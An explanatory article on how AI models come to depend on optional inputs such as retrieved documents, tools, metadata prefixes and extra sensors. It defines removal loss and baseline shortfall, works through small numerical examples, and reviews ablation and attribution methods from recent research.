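# How AI models come to depend on optional inputs, and how that dependence is detected and limited

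## What it means for a model to depend on an optional input

Designers of AI systems often give a model more information than its task requires, such as a document fetched from a database, a page of standing instructions or the reading of a second sensor. Such information is an *optional input* if the designers expect it to help but also expect the system to keep working without it. However, a model that receives the input throughout its training may come to need it, and nobody finds out as long as the input is always there.

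Gangloff and Hůla (2026), in *Knowledge transfer between simple discrete worlds*, give an unusually clear example of a model that depends on an optional input. They trained a small neural network to complete Sudoku-like 6 × 6 number grids. Every row and column must contain each number from 1 to 6 once, and each family of puzzles adds two to four further rules from a pool of 49. (One such rule makes each number in row 6 equal to the number above it in row 1 plus three, wrapping from 6 back to 1.) The network received a short symbolic description of the extra rules before each puzzle. When tested on new combinations of rules that had appeared in training, it completed 98.3% of the grids without an error. With the description blanked out, it completed 37.4%.

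Some fall in accuracy is expected without the description, because the solver has to infer the rules from the numbers already in the grid. But a second network, trained from the start without descriptions, solved 77.7% of such puzzles, about twice as many as the first network solved without its description.

### Contexts and the aids people put in them

Training adjusts a model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, after each batch of examples to bring the output closer to the desired one. Fine-tuning continues this process on narrower material after general training. Once the model is in use, its weights normally stay fixed, but its context, which is all the text or other data it receives before it answers, changes from one request to the next. A language model can therefore get a fact from its weights or from its context. If it can recall the fact from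 its weights with no document supplied, it has *parametric knowledge* of that fact.

Most optional inputs are pieces of context. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search system fetches documents related to a question and places them in the context before the model answers. When a model uses a tool, it issues a call to a calculator or a search engine, for example, and the result comes back as text. A *system prompt* is the set of standing instructions that a deployed model receives before the user's first message. The *chain of thought* (CoT) is the reasoning a model writes out before its final answer. Although the model produces this reasoning itself, it is an input to the answer much as a document is, because a language model generates text piece by piece, and each piece depends on what came before. An experimenter can also remove it.

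Outside language models, the optional input is usually an extra sensor. Many object detectors for self-driving cars combine cameras with LiDAR, which measures distances by laser. *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* (2022) reports that detectors of this type found no objects when all the LiDAR points were missing, even though the cameras were still working. Combining the two sensors doesn't have to cause this failure. In examples from *Reliability-Driven LiDAR-Camera Fusion for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2025), an earlier detector struggles without LiDAR, while a newer design still detects the objects from the camera images.

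### Removal loss and baseline shortfall

The puzzle experiment involved two comparisons, and most of the confusion about dependence comes from running them together. Write S(training, test) for a model's score, where the first entry records whether the model had the input in training and the second whether it has the input in the test. Then:

removal loss = S(with, with) − S(with, without)

baseline shortfall = S(without, without) − S(with, without)

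Removal loss compares the same model with and without the input, while baseline shortfall compares the model with an otherwise similar one that was never trained with the input.

Suppose that models B and C both score 85% with the input. Without it, B scores 55% and C scores 70%. A comparable model that never had the input in training also scores 70%. The removal losses are 30 points for B and 15 for C, and the baseline shortfalls are 15 and 0. When the input is removed, C loses only the help it provided, while B also lacks some of the ability it would have had if it had trained without the input.

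The *gain* is S(with, with) − S(without, without), the advantage of a model that trains and works with the input over one that does neither. Removal loss equals the gain plus the baseline shortfall. For B, this is 30 = 15 + 15, and for C, it is 15 = 15 + 0. The same removal loss can therefore come from a very useful input or from a nearly useless one whose removal leaves the model performing much worse than a model trained without it.

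| Model | With input | Without it | Never trained with it | Removal loss | Gain | Baseline shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 85 | 55 | 70 | 30 | 15 | 15 |
| C | 85 | 70 | 70 | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Puzzle solver, description always present in training | 98.3 | 37.4 | 77.7 | 60.9 | 20.6 | 40.3 |
| Puzzle solver, description absent from half the training examples | 96.5 | 78.4 | 77.7 | 18.1 | 18.8 | −0.7 |

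The last row is a variant that Gangloff and Hůla trained with the description randomly blanked out half the time. It is a real counterpart of model C. With the description, it scores about two points below the ordinary solver, and without it, it matches the network that never had one. So a solver can benefit from the description without the ordinary solver's 40-point shortfall. The figures are averages over four training runs on a single selection of puzzles, and the size of the improvement could well differ on another.

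A large removal loss can be entirely innocent. The tasks in *CL-bench* (2026), a test of how well models learn from material in their context, depend on facts that experts invented or took from obscure fields. With the contexts removed, GPT-5.1 solved 0.9% of a random sample of 1,000 tasks. No ability has gone missing there, because no comparable model could have known the facts either. (By the same token, these contexts are not optional inputs: nobody expects the system to work without them.)

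It is harder to decide how closely the comparison model must match the model being tested. Gangloff and Hůla's network without descriptions scored 75.4%, but 77.7% when they padded its input with blanks to the same length as the other network's, so padding alone changed the shortfall by about two points. For large language models, a second full training run is expensive, and the natural substitute is the model as it stood before fine-tuning. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026) makes this comparison for a method that trains language models to call tools only when a question requires them. Tested without tools, the larger of its two models scored 74.3% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, against 74.2% before the tool training, and 91.4% against 91.6% on school mathematics problems. The shortfall is practically zero, which shows that tool training did not make the model worse without tools. But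 the earlier model had not had the additional practice, so the comparison does not show whether the same amount of practice without tools would have taught the model more.

*Ablation* means removing, blanking or replacing an input or a component to see how behaviour changes, but usage varies on whether the model is then retrained. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* defines it as removing a feature and then retraining the model without it. That procedure gives S(without, without), from which the gain can be calculated. Removing the input from a finished model gives S(with, without), from which the removal loss can be calculated. Calculating the shortfall requires both scores.

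*Does a prosody-trained representation help beyond trainable fusion?* (2026) distinguishes two tests on a speech model with an auxiliary input. In one, a network is trained from the start with zeros in place of that input. In the other, a network trained with the real input is then tested with zeros. The paper treats the second result as a sanity check only, because the network's training never included an all-zero input and part of any drop in performance may be a reaction to unfamiliar input. The same caution applies to the puzzle solver, whose training often included blanks in place of a third or fourth rule but never an entirely blank description. That reaction still matters to an engineer who wants to know what happens when the input fails, because it would contribute to the drop in performance.

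### Presence and content

A model can depend on the information in an input or merely on the input's presence. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) reports a clear example of the second kind in small language models of about 120 million parameters. Some of these models always had a special start-of-text marker in first position during training. The marker is identical every time, so it carries no information about the text that follows. With the marker in place, such a model had a loss of 2.69. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, and 2.69 corresponds roughly to choosing among 15 equally likely continuations. Without the marker, the loss was 7.56, or about 1,900 continuations. A model trained without the fixed marker had a loss of 2.70 on the same text, also without the marker. Removing the marker therefore raised the first model's loss by 4.87, of which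 only 0.01 was the marker's benefit over training without it, and the other 4.86 came from the model's dependence on the marker's presence.

An experimenter can test whether an input's content matters by keeping the input but making its content uninformative. *How Much Do Structural Tools Help Small Coding Agents?* (Bellam, 2026) did this with search tools for programming agents. Nine models had to find the functions in a code base that needed changing to resolve a reported issue. One group of runs had only plain text search, and another also had tools that return related pieces of code. A placebo group had tools with the same names and output format that returned random pieces of the same code base. For a model with 4 billion parameters, the real tools raised the success rate from 11.4% to 21.4%. For most models, the placebo did about as well as plain text search. The real tools beat the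 placebo for eight of the nine models, so the benefit came from the information they returned.

For two of the small models, however, the placebo was worse than having no extra tools, by 2.0 and 4.4 percentage points. An input with bad content can do more harm than a missing one. *Knowing When to Ask* reports a similar result for its tool-trained models on 200 questions they could answer from parametric knowledge. When the experimenters forced a search and returned nothing, the larger model's accuracy fell from 85.5% to 83.0%. It fell to 79.5% when the search returned an irrelevant passage and to 78.0% when it returned garbled text. A model may handle a missing input well and still fail on a bad one, so testing one case is a poor substitute for testing the other.

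### Performance and behaviour

The scores so far measure correct answers, but the same subtractions work for any measurable behavior, such as the share of dangerous requests that a model refuses or the share of its replies that are polite. The results can differ between measures. Suppose a chatbot answers exam questions equally well with and without its system prompt, but refuses far fewer dangerous requests without it. Its removal loss is zero for accuracy and large for safety, so a team that measured only accuracy would consider the system prompt dispensable.

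A change in behaviour can also look like a loss of ability. In *When Tools Get in the Way*, Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked six language models 500 simple factual questions each, and the models answered 98.2% of them correctly. When the models were also given a related but unnecessary tool, such as a weather lookup for a question about weather instruments, correct answers fell to 63.5%. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite dropped from 99.4% to 23.4%, though it called the tool in fewer than 8% of cases. Asked about an anemometer, which it had identified correctly before, it replied that it could only provide weather information. Two of the six models were hardly affected. Adding one sentence of instruction restored most of the lost correct answers, so the models must have retained the knowledge.

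This case involves adding an input, but the effect of removing one is equally hard to interpret. *The Bicameral Model* (2026) describes a language model that was trained to receive a helper model's calculations and prints spaces indefinitely when no calculation arrives. It scores zero on such a problem, but that score is little evidence of how much arithmetic it could do. Likewise, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Context Reliance in Unstructured Knowledge Editing*, found that a model struggled to recall facts it had learned from a passage when the preceding sentences were missing, but could largely recall them once those sentences were restored. Baseline shortfall therefore measures ability that is lost in practice. Further experiments are needed to determine whether the model never learned the ability or has it in its weights but fails to use it.

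### Why ordinary tests miss the dependence

Models are usually evaluated on data held out from training. This guards against memorised answers but does not reveal dependence on an optional input, because the held-out examples come from the same source as the training examples and carry the same inputs. Every test puzzle has its description, and every test sequence has its marker. *Do More Modalities Always Help?* (2026) formally defines the missing-input case for models that take several kinds of input, such as text and images. The model is trained on the full set (x₁, …, x_M), and at deployment one member is replaced by a null symbol, which does not appear in an ordinary test set.

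B and C tie at 85% on the ordinary test, which can even favour the wrong model. Of the two puzzle solvers trained with descriptions, the dependent one scores higher, 98.3% to 96.5%. Anyone who chose it on that basis would gain less than two points of accuracy but lose 41 points whenever the description was missing.

Engineers met a version of this problem well before language models became common. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) describes underutilized data dependencies, which are input signals that add little to a model's accuracy but make the system vulnerable if they change. In the paper's example, a company adopts new product numbers and, to ease the transition, keeps both the old and new numbers as inputs. The model continues to rely on the old numbers for some products. A year later, someone deletes the code that fills in the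 old numbers, and the model's predictions get worse. In the terms used above, the gain from the old numbers was close to zero, and nearly all of the removal loss was shortfall.

Sculley and colleagues listed several ways in which such inputs get into a system. Some were once useful but have become redundant, some were added in a bundle that nobody tested item by item, and some were added for a tiny improvement in accuracy. In other cases, two inputs are strongly correlated and training gives weight to the wrong one. Their remedy was to run leave-one-feature-out evaluations regularly, dropping each input in turn, and to remove those the model could do without. This is good practice for inputs that add almost nothing. It doesn't address dependence on inputs like the puzzle descriptions, which engineers would keep because the evaluations would show that they bring a real gain of 20 points.

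## How training creates the dependence

A baseline shortfall can occur even when nothing goes wrong in training. It appears in a model with only two inputs and two weights, after training has found the best possible values for both weights. Readers can check every number in a model this small by hand.

### A worked example with two inputs

Suppose a model estimates a quantity y that has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The model always receives x, which is y plus random noise with a variance of 1. It also receives an optional input z, which is y plus independent noise with a variance of 0.25, so z is more accurate than x. The estimate is ax + bz, and training sets the weights a and b to minimize the average squared error.

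The estimate contains a + b times y itself, plus a times the noise in x and b times the noise in z. Because y and the noises are independent, the average squared error is a simple sum:

error = (1 − a − b)² + a² + 0.25b²

Where the error is lowest, a tiny change in either weight makes no difference to it. This gives 1 − a − b = a and 1 − a − b = 0.25b, so a = 1/6 and b = 4/6. The error is then 1/36 + 1/36 + 4/36 = 6/36, or 0.167.

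If z fails and the system fills in a zero, the estimate is x/6. Its error is (5/6)² + (1/6)² = 26/36, or 0.722. A model fitted on x alone gives x a weight of 1/2, and its error is (1/2)² + (1/2)² = 18/36, or 0.500. Because lower errors are better, the order of subtraction is the reverse of that in the previous section. The removal loss is 20/36, the sum of a gain of 12/36 and a baseline shortfall of 8/36.

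The model has not lost any information about x, but 1/6 is the right weight only while z supplies most of the estimate. Without z, the estimates are a third of the size they should be, and tripling them would correct them completely. More training data would not help, because 1/6 is already the best weight as long as every example includes z.

The choice of zero also matters, because the model treats it as an accurate measurement, which suggests that y is close to zero. If the system instead filled in the best guess of z given x, which is x/2, the estimate would be x/6 + (4/6)(x/2) = x/2, the same as that of the model fitted on x alone. A larger network could learn to recognise a blank and give x more weight, but training that never includes blanks doesn't push it to do so.

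The shortfall grows with the quality of the optional input, because a more accurate z leaves less work for x:

| Noise variance of z | Weight on x | Error with z | Error with z set to zero | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.444 | 0.444 | 0.506 | 0.006 |
| 0.25 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.722 | 0.222 |
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.981 | 0.481 |

When the model loses a nearly perfect z, its error is only slightly below 1, the error it would get by guessing zero every time.

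### New facts and the text around them

A language model learns a fact from a passage by predicting the passage one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, with all the earlier tokens in its context. When someone later asks about the fact, most of that text is missing. Zhou and colleagues proved, for a very simple model, that a single training step can make recall of the new fact depend on the missing text.

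The model has one layer of attention, the mechanism that sets how much each earlier token contributes to the next prediction. Almost all the attention goes to two tokens. One is relevant to the fact, such as a person's name, and the other is incidental, such as a word from the previous sentence.

Suppose the name and the incidental token receive equal attention. The model adds their contributions and scales the mixture to a length of 1, so each contribution is weighted by 1/√2, or about 0.71. Before training, the name alone gives some old answers a score of 0.71 and the new answer a score of zero. The incidental token gives different old answers the same score of 0.71. In the mixture, each of these old answers scores 0.71 × 0.71 = 0.5.

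The training step raises the new answer's score for both tokens, in proportion to their strength. With a learning rate (the size of the step) of 0.8, each token's score for the new answer rises from zero to 0.8 × 0.71 = 0.57. When both tokens are present, each adds 0.71 × 0.57 to the new answer's score, for a total of 0.8, and the new answer scores higher than the old ones. When the incidental token is missing, the name receives all the attention, so its strength is 1. The new answer then scores 0.57 and the name's old answers score 0.71, so the model gives an old answer.

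More generally, if the incidental token receives δ times as much attention as the relevant one, the theorem gives the old answers a score of 1/√(1 + δ²) and requires a learning rate between 1/(1 + δ²) and 1. If δ is greater than 1, the learning rate must also exceed δ/(1 + δ²), a condition missing from the proof. Otherwise, one of the incidental token's old answers scores highest even in the full context. With a learning rate above 1, the new answer would score highest on the name alone. The theorem also assumes a very large vocabulary, a single example and a single step. It therefore shows that ordinary training can tie a fact to incidental text. The paper makes the stronger claim that this effect is an inherent consequence of gradient-based training.

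Zhou and colleagues also fine-tuned models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on short passages and asked about the facts in the order they appeared. If recall depends on the preceding text, the models should recall later facts less accurately, because more of their context is missing. Answers about facts after the sixth scored up to 38.3% lower than answers about the first fact on BERT score, which compares meanings, and up to 56.0% lower on ROUGE, which compares wording. For example, the second sentence of one passage said that the actress Blanchette Brunoy began her career in the 1930s, but a fine-tuned Llama 3 model answered "the 1990s". Restoring the preceding text largely reversed the loss. The experimenters made sure that the restored text did not contain the answer, so the model could not copy it.

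Some of that recovery may come from clues that would help even a model that had never trained on the passage. Recall also declined for later facts when the experimenters trained on each sentence separately, with no preceding text to depend on. Zhou and colleagues' explanation is that words such as "he" and "it" have nothing to refer to in an isolated sentence, so the model learns from incomplete information. This is plausible, but it means that dependence on earlier text is not the only reason for the decline. Weak learning doesn't explain the decline well either, because recall still declined after 30 training steps instead of 10, and the decline was steeper in larger models. Penalizing the model during training for predictions that change when distant text is missing reduced the decline but did not eliminate it.

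A more direct test changes only the context during learning. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, taught small language models invented facts in the form "The capital of X is Y". One model could complete that sentence for nearly every country but gave no correct answers after "- Capital of X:". They then repeated the training with the same sentences, but just before each answer they shifted the network's internal state towards the state that a differently worded request produces. When tested without any shift, the model had an accuracy of 94.3% after "The capital of X:", compared with 2.4% after ordinary training and 10.0% after training with a random shift. In a larger model, the targeted shift raised accuracy from 48.2% to 99.3%, but a random shift also raised it to 72.2%, so part of the effect did not depend on the shift's target. The network's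 state while it learns a fact therefore helps determine which requests will later retrieve it.

In these experiments, the words just before the answer mattered most. Accuracy was 2% when the request repeated only the last word before the answer in the training sentence, and 97% when it repeated the last four. Putting an unrelated 30-token passage before the request had little effect. This is compatible with Zhou and colleagues' result, because these facts came from isolated sentences, with no earlier text to tie them to.

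Earlier training can also prevent the dependence on wording. Jang and colleagues first trained another model on different facts in five forms, such as questions and short labels, and then taught it the new capitals with the same sentences as before. It answered 97.7% of the "- Capital of X:" requests, a form absent from both stages of training. Differently worded requests produced similar internal states in this model, so a fact learned through one wording was available through another. Even earlier training on wrong capitals helped considerably.

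### Prefixes with little or no meaning

A model can learn to depend on a meaningless string as well as on related preceding text. In *Conditional Language Learning with Context*, Zhang, Li and Wu (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 models on 18 medical textbooks. Ordinary fine-tuning on such books makes a model expect medical text everywhere, which worsens its predictions of the opening words of general web pages. In one version of the experiment, the same random string of letters and digits preceded every training document. The resulting model's predictions on web pages without the string hardly changed, because it had learned to expect medical text when the string was present. After fine-tuning, the string made the word "bone" more likely, whereas before it had favoured "CPU".

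Zhang and colleagues describe this as explaining away. If c is a property that all the documents share, such as being about medicine, the probability of a document x factors as:

p(x) = p(c) × p(x | c)

Training on the document alone can raise either factor, and raising p(c) is an easy way to improve the predictions for every document. If a prefix already signals the topic, training has less to correct. With the prefix "Following is an excerpt from a medical textbook", the gradient, which measures how strongly training changes the weights, shrank from 1.93 to 1.13 for the 7-billion-parameter model. A random identifier does not signal medicine at first, but because it accompanies every document, the model soon learns to treat it as if it did.

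Without the prefix, the models still answered questions about the textbooks roughly as well as models with ordinary fine-tuning. This makes sense, since a prefix that never varies cannot help to predict what distinguishes one document from another. Zhang and colleagues saw the effect as an advantage because the models forgot less of their general knowledge. It becomes a problem, known as conditionalization, when a behaviour that developers want everywhere attaches to the prefix.

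Prefixes that vary can also affect ability. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.6-billion-parameter model from scratch with each document's web domain (such as en.wikipedia.org) placed before its text. Tested without domains, the model averaged 50.3 on ten benchmarks, while a comparable model trained without domains averaged 55.7. This is a baseline shortfall of 5.4 points, though it comes from a single training run of each model. On a set of difficult school science questions, the shortfall was 13.9 points.

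In a version of the method that ended with training on plain documents, replacing the domains with random strings gave the same average score, 56.7. The benefit evidently came from marking which documents shared a domain, rather than from the meaning of the domain names.

However, *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found no significant shortfall in models trained on artificial languages. Without the labels describing each text's source, these models predicted the next token as well as models trained without labels, and with the labels they did better. The two papers measured different things, which may explain part of the disagreement. Gao and colleagues found that prediction loss was a poor guide to benchmark scores. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the largest changes in loss were confined to the first few tokens of a text, so an average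 over the whole text could easily hide them.

### Competition between inputs

The worked example had only one best pair of weights. When two inputs carry the same information, many pairs work equally well, and which one the model ends up with depends on how training proceeds. Suppose z is 3x, the same measurement on a larger scale. Any weights with a + 3b = 1/2 then give the lowest error, 0.500. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the error. If both weights start at zero, b grows three times as fast as a, and training stops at a = 0.05 and b = 0.15.

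Here z supplies nine-tenths of the estimate, although it adds no information beyond x. Setting z to zero raises the error to (0.95)² + (0.05)² = 0.905. The gain is zero, so the entire removal loss is shortfall. The same was true of the old product numbers that a company kept alongside its new ones.

Neural networks have a further problem, because they must also learn how to extract information from each input. Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When would Vision-Proprioception Policies Fail in Robotic Manipulation?*, studied robot arms that learn to copy demonstrated movements. The robots receive camera images and proprioception, which consists here of seven numbers for the gripper's position, orientation and degree of opening. A separate part of the network, or branch, processes each input, and the network adds their contributions to predict the next movement. Training changes the weights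 of the vision branch in proportion to a product of three factors:

(predicted movement − demonstrated movement) × (effect of the visual features on the prediction) × (effect of the vision weights on those features)

Both branches share the first factor. Once proprioception brings the prediction close to the demonstrated movement, this factor is small and the vision branch almost stops learning. Proprioception tends to do this before vision because its signals are simple. When the gripper closes, one number goes from 1 to 0, while the image may change by only a few pixels. But proprioception does not measure where an object is, and the tests placed objects in new positions.

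The optional input was harmful even while it was present, since robots with both inputs did worse than robots with cameras alone on all eight simulated tasks. In a two-part assembly task, robots with both inputs succeeded 74.6% of the time, compared with 82.6% for robots with cameras alone. Lu and colleagues also let the network with both inputs take over from a camera-only network for ten time steps. This had little effect while the robot continued a steady movement, but it lowered the success rate when the robot had to locate a part.

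The equation shows how proprioception could hold back the vision branch, and an experiment suggests that it did. Researchers froze the vision branch and trained a new output network on its features. This reached only 61% on the assembly task, well below the camera-only robot, so the features were probably poorer. When the researchers weakened the training updates to the proprioception branch around changes of movement, the same test of the vision branch gave 74%, and the complete robot succeeded 94.2% of the time. Rescaling the output removed the shortfall in the least-squares example, but it would not fix the robot trained without this change, because its vision branch had not learned enough.

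### Inputs that change after training

An optional input can also remain available but become less reliable. Suppose that after training the noise in z rises from a variance of 0.25 to 4. The model still gives z a weight of 4/6, so its error is 1/36 + 1/36 + (16/36) × 4 = 66/36, or 1.83, compared with 0.722 when z is set to zero. The model has a higher error than one trained without z as soon as z becomes noisier than x.

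Xie, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *In-N-Out*, found a similar pattern in satellite data. They compared models with and without extra inputs, both on data like the training data and on data from a different setting. For cropland, the models trained on images from Iowa, Missouri and Illinois, and the new setting was Indiana and Kentucky. For land cover, such as grassland, the new setting was Africa. A third dataset, CelebA, consists of photographs of celebrities, and the new setting was people wearing hats. The figures are percentages of correct answers:

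| Task | Extra input | Familiar setting, without → with | New setting, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cropland | Location and vegetation data | 94.5 → 95.3 | 90.3 → 84.2 |
| Land cover | Climate data | 75.9 → 76.6 | 58.3 → 54.8 |
| CelebA (gender) | Attributes such as makeup or a beard | 90.5 → 92.4 | 72.6 → 77.4 |

On both satellite tasks, the extra input helped a little in the familiar setting and hurt in the new one, although the land cover differences are small compared with the variation between runs. On CelebA, the extra input helped in both settings, perhaps because makeup and beards are about as informative for people with hats as for people without.

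For cropland, the result depended on which extra input the model received. With vegetation data but no location, accuracy in the new states was 1.5 points higher than without any extra input. Coordinates helped the model fill in gaps between places it had seen, but were misleading in places it had not seen.

Xie and colleagues also analysed linear models mathematically, assuming that the target depends on the ordinary input and on a hidden factor that only the extra input reveals. With enough training data, a model that uses the extra input has a lower error in the familiar setting than one that doesn't. But its weight on that input is never exactly right, and if the input varies much more widely in a new setting, a tiny mistake in the weight causes a large error in the prediction. For any amount of training data, there is a new setting in which the model that uses the extra input does worse,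 on average, than the model without it.

The remedy was to use the extra data during training without making it an input to the final model. One model learned to predict the extra data from the ordinary input, which gave it useful features. Another model, which received the extra data, labelled additional training examples for it. Using only the ordinary satellite images, the finished model classified cropland correctly in 95.5% of cases in the familiar states and 91.9% in the new ones, better in both than the model without extra data.

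## Measuring dependence by removing inputs

In the two-input model of the previous section, losing z did less harm when the system filled in a good guess than when it filled in a zero. The measured loss therefore depends on what takes the input's place. Experimenters have at least six options, and each answers a different question:

| Ablation | What the experimenter does | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
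| Delete | Takes the input out and closes the gap | How well does the system work when the input never arrives? |
| Blank | Keeps the slot but fills it with zeros, an empty field or a black image | How well does it work when the source fails and the slot remains? |
| Equal-length filler | Replaces the content with the same number of meaningless tokens | Does the content matter, apart from the input's length and position? |
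| Shuffle | Rearranges the parts of the input | Does the order matter, or only which parts are there? |
| Swap | Substitutes the same kind of input from another example | Must the input fit this example, or will any typical one do? |
| Contradict | Substitutes false information | Does the model follow the input when it is wrong? |

Deleting or blanking an input imitates a real failure. A search that finds nothing may leave the prompt shorter, while a broken camera may keep sending black frames, so an engineer should copy the failure the system is likely to meet. The other options are better for finding out what the model uses.

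Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, used filler to study a driving model that takes in camera images, writes out its reasoning and then chooses a direction through an underground car park. They replaced the text between the reasoning markers with an equal number of padding tokens, then recalculated the probability of the correct decision. They replaced images with a black frame that took up the same number of tokens.

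Deleting the reasoning would have removed its content, but it would also have shortened the text, moved the decision to an earlier position, and given the model the format meant for a model that does not reason in writing. Any of these changes could lower performance. Replacing the reasoning with padding removes the content but keeps the length, positions and markers the same. Compared with padding, the real reasoning raised the log-probability of the correct decision by 1.81 on average, which corresponds to making it about six times as likely. The start-of-text marker described earlier, by contrast, had no informative content, so the effect of deleting it was entirely structural.

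Replacing an input with a wrong one can sharply lower a model's score even when the input brings no benefit. When Lin and colleagues substituted a fixed, mismatched piece of reasoning, the model's score on navigation decisions fell from 72.1% to 11.8%. When they kept the model's own reasoning but randomly reversed its directions, the score fell to 16.8%. Yet a model trained without written reasoning scored 73.5%. The first model evidently follows its reasoning even when the reasoning is wrong, but the drops don't show that a model needs written reasoning to do the task.

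The two-input model makes it possible to calculate how much the choice of ablation matters. Its estimate is always x/6 + 4z/6, and only the value in place of z changes:

| Value in place of z | Error |
|---|---|
| The real z | 0.167 |
| The best guess of z given x | 0.500 |
| Zero | 0.722 |
| A random value of z that is typical for this x | 0.833 |
| The z of another example | 1.278 |
| The real z with its sign reversed | 2.389 |

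A model that ignored both inputs and always guessed zero would have an error of 1. Swapping in another example's z produces an error above 1, because the model gives the wrong value as much weight as it would give the right one. The resulting error reflects both the loss of useful information and the harm done by misleading information.

### When an ablated input is unlike the training data

The main objection to removal experiments is that part of the drop in performance may be a reaction to unfamiliar input. An image classifier trained only on complete photographs may treat a grey rectangle covering part of an image as an object. The experimenter may then wrongly attribute the resulting drop to the loss of the hidden pixels.

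*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) calls the resulting distortion missingness bias and measures it by comparing how often a model predicts each class on complete inputs and on inputs with randomly ablated parts. Suppose a medical classifier labels 30% of complete scans healthy, but 80% of the same scans when random patches are blanked out. The blanks must be causing the extra "healthy" predictions. The paper proposes a calibration step that corrects this shift, which should make the scores for individual parts of an image more trustworthy. But an engineer who wants to know how the deployed system will handle a real blank needs the uncorrected result.

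The same problem arises when researchers ablate parts of the network itself. In *GKnow* (2026), setting five neurons of the language model Olmo to zero made personal pronouns less likely where the model should have predicted one, as expected. It also made unrelated words such as verbs more likely, which suggests that it did more than remove information about gender. The paper notes that setting neurons to their average values has the same weakness, since that can also create a state that never occurred in training.

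One way to separate the effect of losing content from the effect of a strange input is to run a matched control, a change that is just as strange but keeps the important information. If deleting a relevant document lowers the score by 30 points and deleting an irrelevant document of the same length lowers it by 12, the loss of relevant content probably accounts for about 18 points. Bellam's placebo search tools were based on the same logic. Controls require extra runs, and someone has to decide which content is irrelevant. The subtraction also assumes that the two effects add up.

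Lin and colleagues give a weaker reply. They accept that a black frame is unusual, but argue that any resulting bias is the same in every condition and so doesn't affect the ranking. This is reasonable when one model is tested on several tasks of the same kind, but less convincing when the conditions involve differently trained models, as some of theirs do, because training may change how a model reacts to a black frame.

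Another option is to retrain the model without the input, so that the test conditions match those in training. This requires another training run and, as explained earlier, measures the gain instead of the removal loss. Training with the input blank half the time, as Gangloff and Hůla did, also avoids the mismatch, but it produces a different model from the one under test.

Resampling keeps the trained model and replaces the removed input with realistic values. Taking these values from other examples is easy but may produce unrealistic combinations, such as a question about penguins with a document about tax law. A better method draws values that are typical given the other inputs. In the two-input example, a single such draw gives an error of 0.833, even though the pair of inputs looks exactly like training data. Averaging the model's estimates over many draws cancels the random errors and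 gives x/2, with an error of 0.500.

That is the error of a model fitted on x alone, obtained without retraining. The two errors match because, if a model's estimate is the true average of y given both inputs, averaging it over all plausible values of z gives the true average of y given x alone. The method requires many runs per example and, more seriously, a reliable way to generate plausible values of z. For a missing document, that would mean writing many documents that a search might have returned for the same question, in the right proportions.

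### Leave-one-out attribution and overlapping documents

A RAG system may put ten documents into the context, and removing all of them shows only what they contribute together. Leave-one-out attribution scores each document by removing it alone. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, define the score of a source (a document, paragraph or sentence) as:

score = log p(response | question, full context) − log p(response | question, context without the source)

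The response is the one the model originally gave, right or wrong, so a high score means the source made this response more likely. The same subtraction works with accuracy over many questions.

Redundancy defeats this method. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly with two documents, 88% with either one missing and 40% with both missing. Leave-one-out credits each document with 2 points, a total of 4, although the two documents together are worth 50. If a and b equal 1 when the experimenter removes document A or B and 0 otherwise, the accuracy is:

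accuracy = 90 − 2a − 2b − 46ab

The last term is zero unless both documents are missing, so removing one at a time can never reveal it.

The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint gain, averages each document's contribution over every order in which the documents could be added. Document A raises accuracy from 40% to 88% when added first and from 88% to 90% when added second, so it contributes 48 points in one order and 2 in the other, an average of 25. B also averages 25, so the credits add up to the full gain of 50 points.

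But the Shapley value can also conceal something. Suppose the model needs both documents, because one names a person and the other gives that person's birthplace:

| | Either document is enough | Both are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with both | 90 | 90 |
| Accuracy with one | 88 | 40 |
| Accuracy with neither | 40 | 40 |
| Leave-one-out credit for each | 2 | 50 |
| Shapley value for each | 25 | 25 |

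The Shapley values are the same in both systems, although losing one document does almost no harm in the first and is disastrous in the second. Leave-one-out correctly measures the effect of removing document A alone in both cases. However, two small leave-one-out scores don't show that the model would still work without both documents.

*Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same failure in systems of several cooperating language models. If every model has an identical copy, removing any one model changes little, because its copy does the same work. *MaxShapley* (2025) criticizes leave-one-out for the same reason in AI search, where sources often repeat one another.

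Exact Shapley values take a lot of computation because they require a score for every subset of the documents. Ten documents have 1,024 subsets, and 20 have more than a million. Sampling reduces the number of subsets to score, but *MaxShapley* notes that each sample still requires a computationally intensive evaluation of the model. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) uses Shapley values to measure each document's effect on each token of the answer. One of its steps treats the documents as independent, which the paper acknowledges is unrealistic because documents retrieved for the same question tend to overlap.

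In *CUE-R*, Jain and Vedam (2026) looked for such interactions in a real question-answering system. They gave the model Qwen-3 8B questions from HotpotQA, which typically require facts from two Wikipedia articles, along with five retrieved passages per question. They then removed one passage, replaced it with a related but unhelpful one, or duplicated it. Where possible, they chose a passage that the model had reported using and that the dataset marks as relevant.

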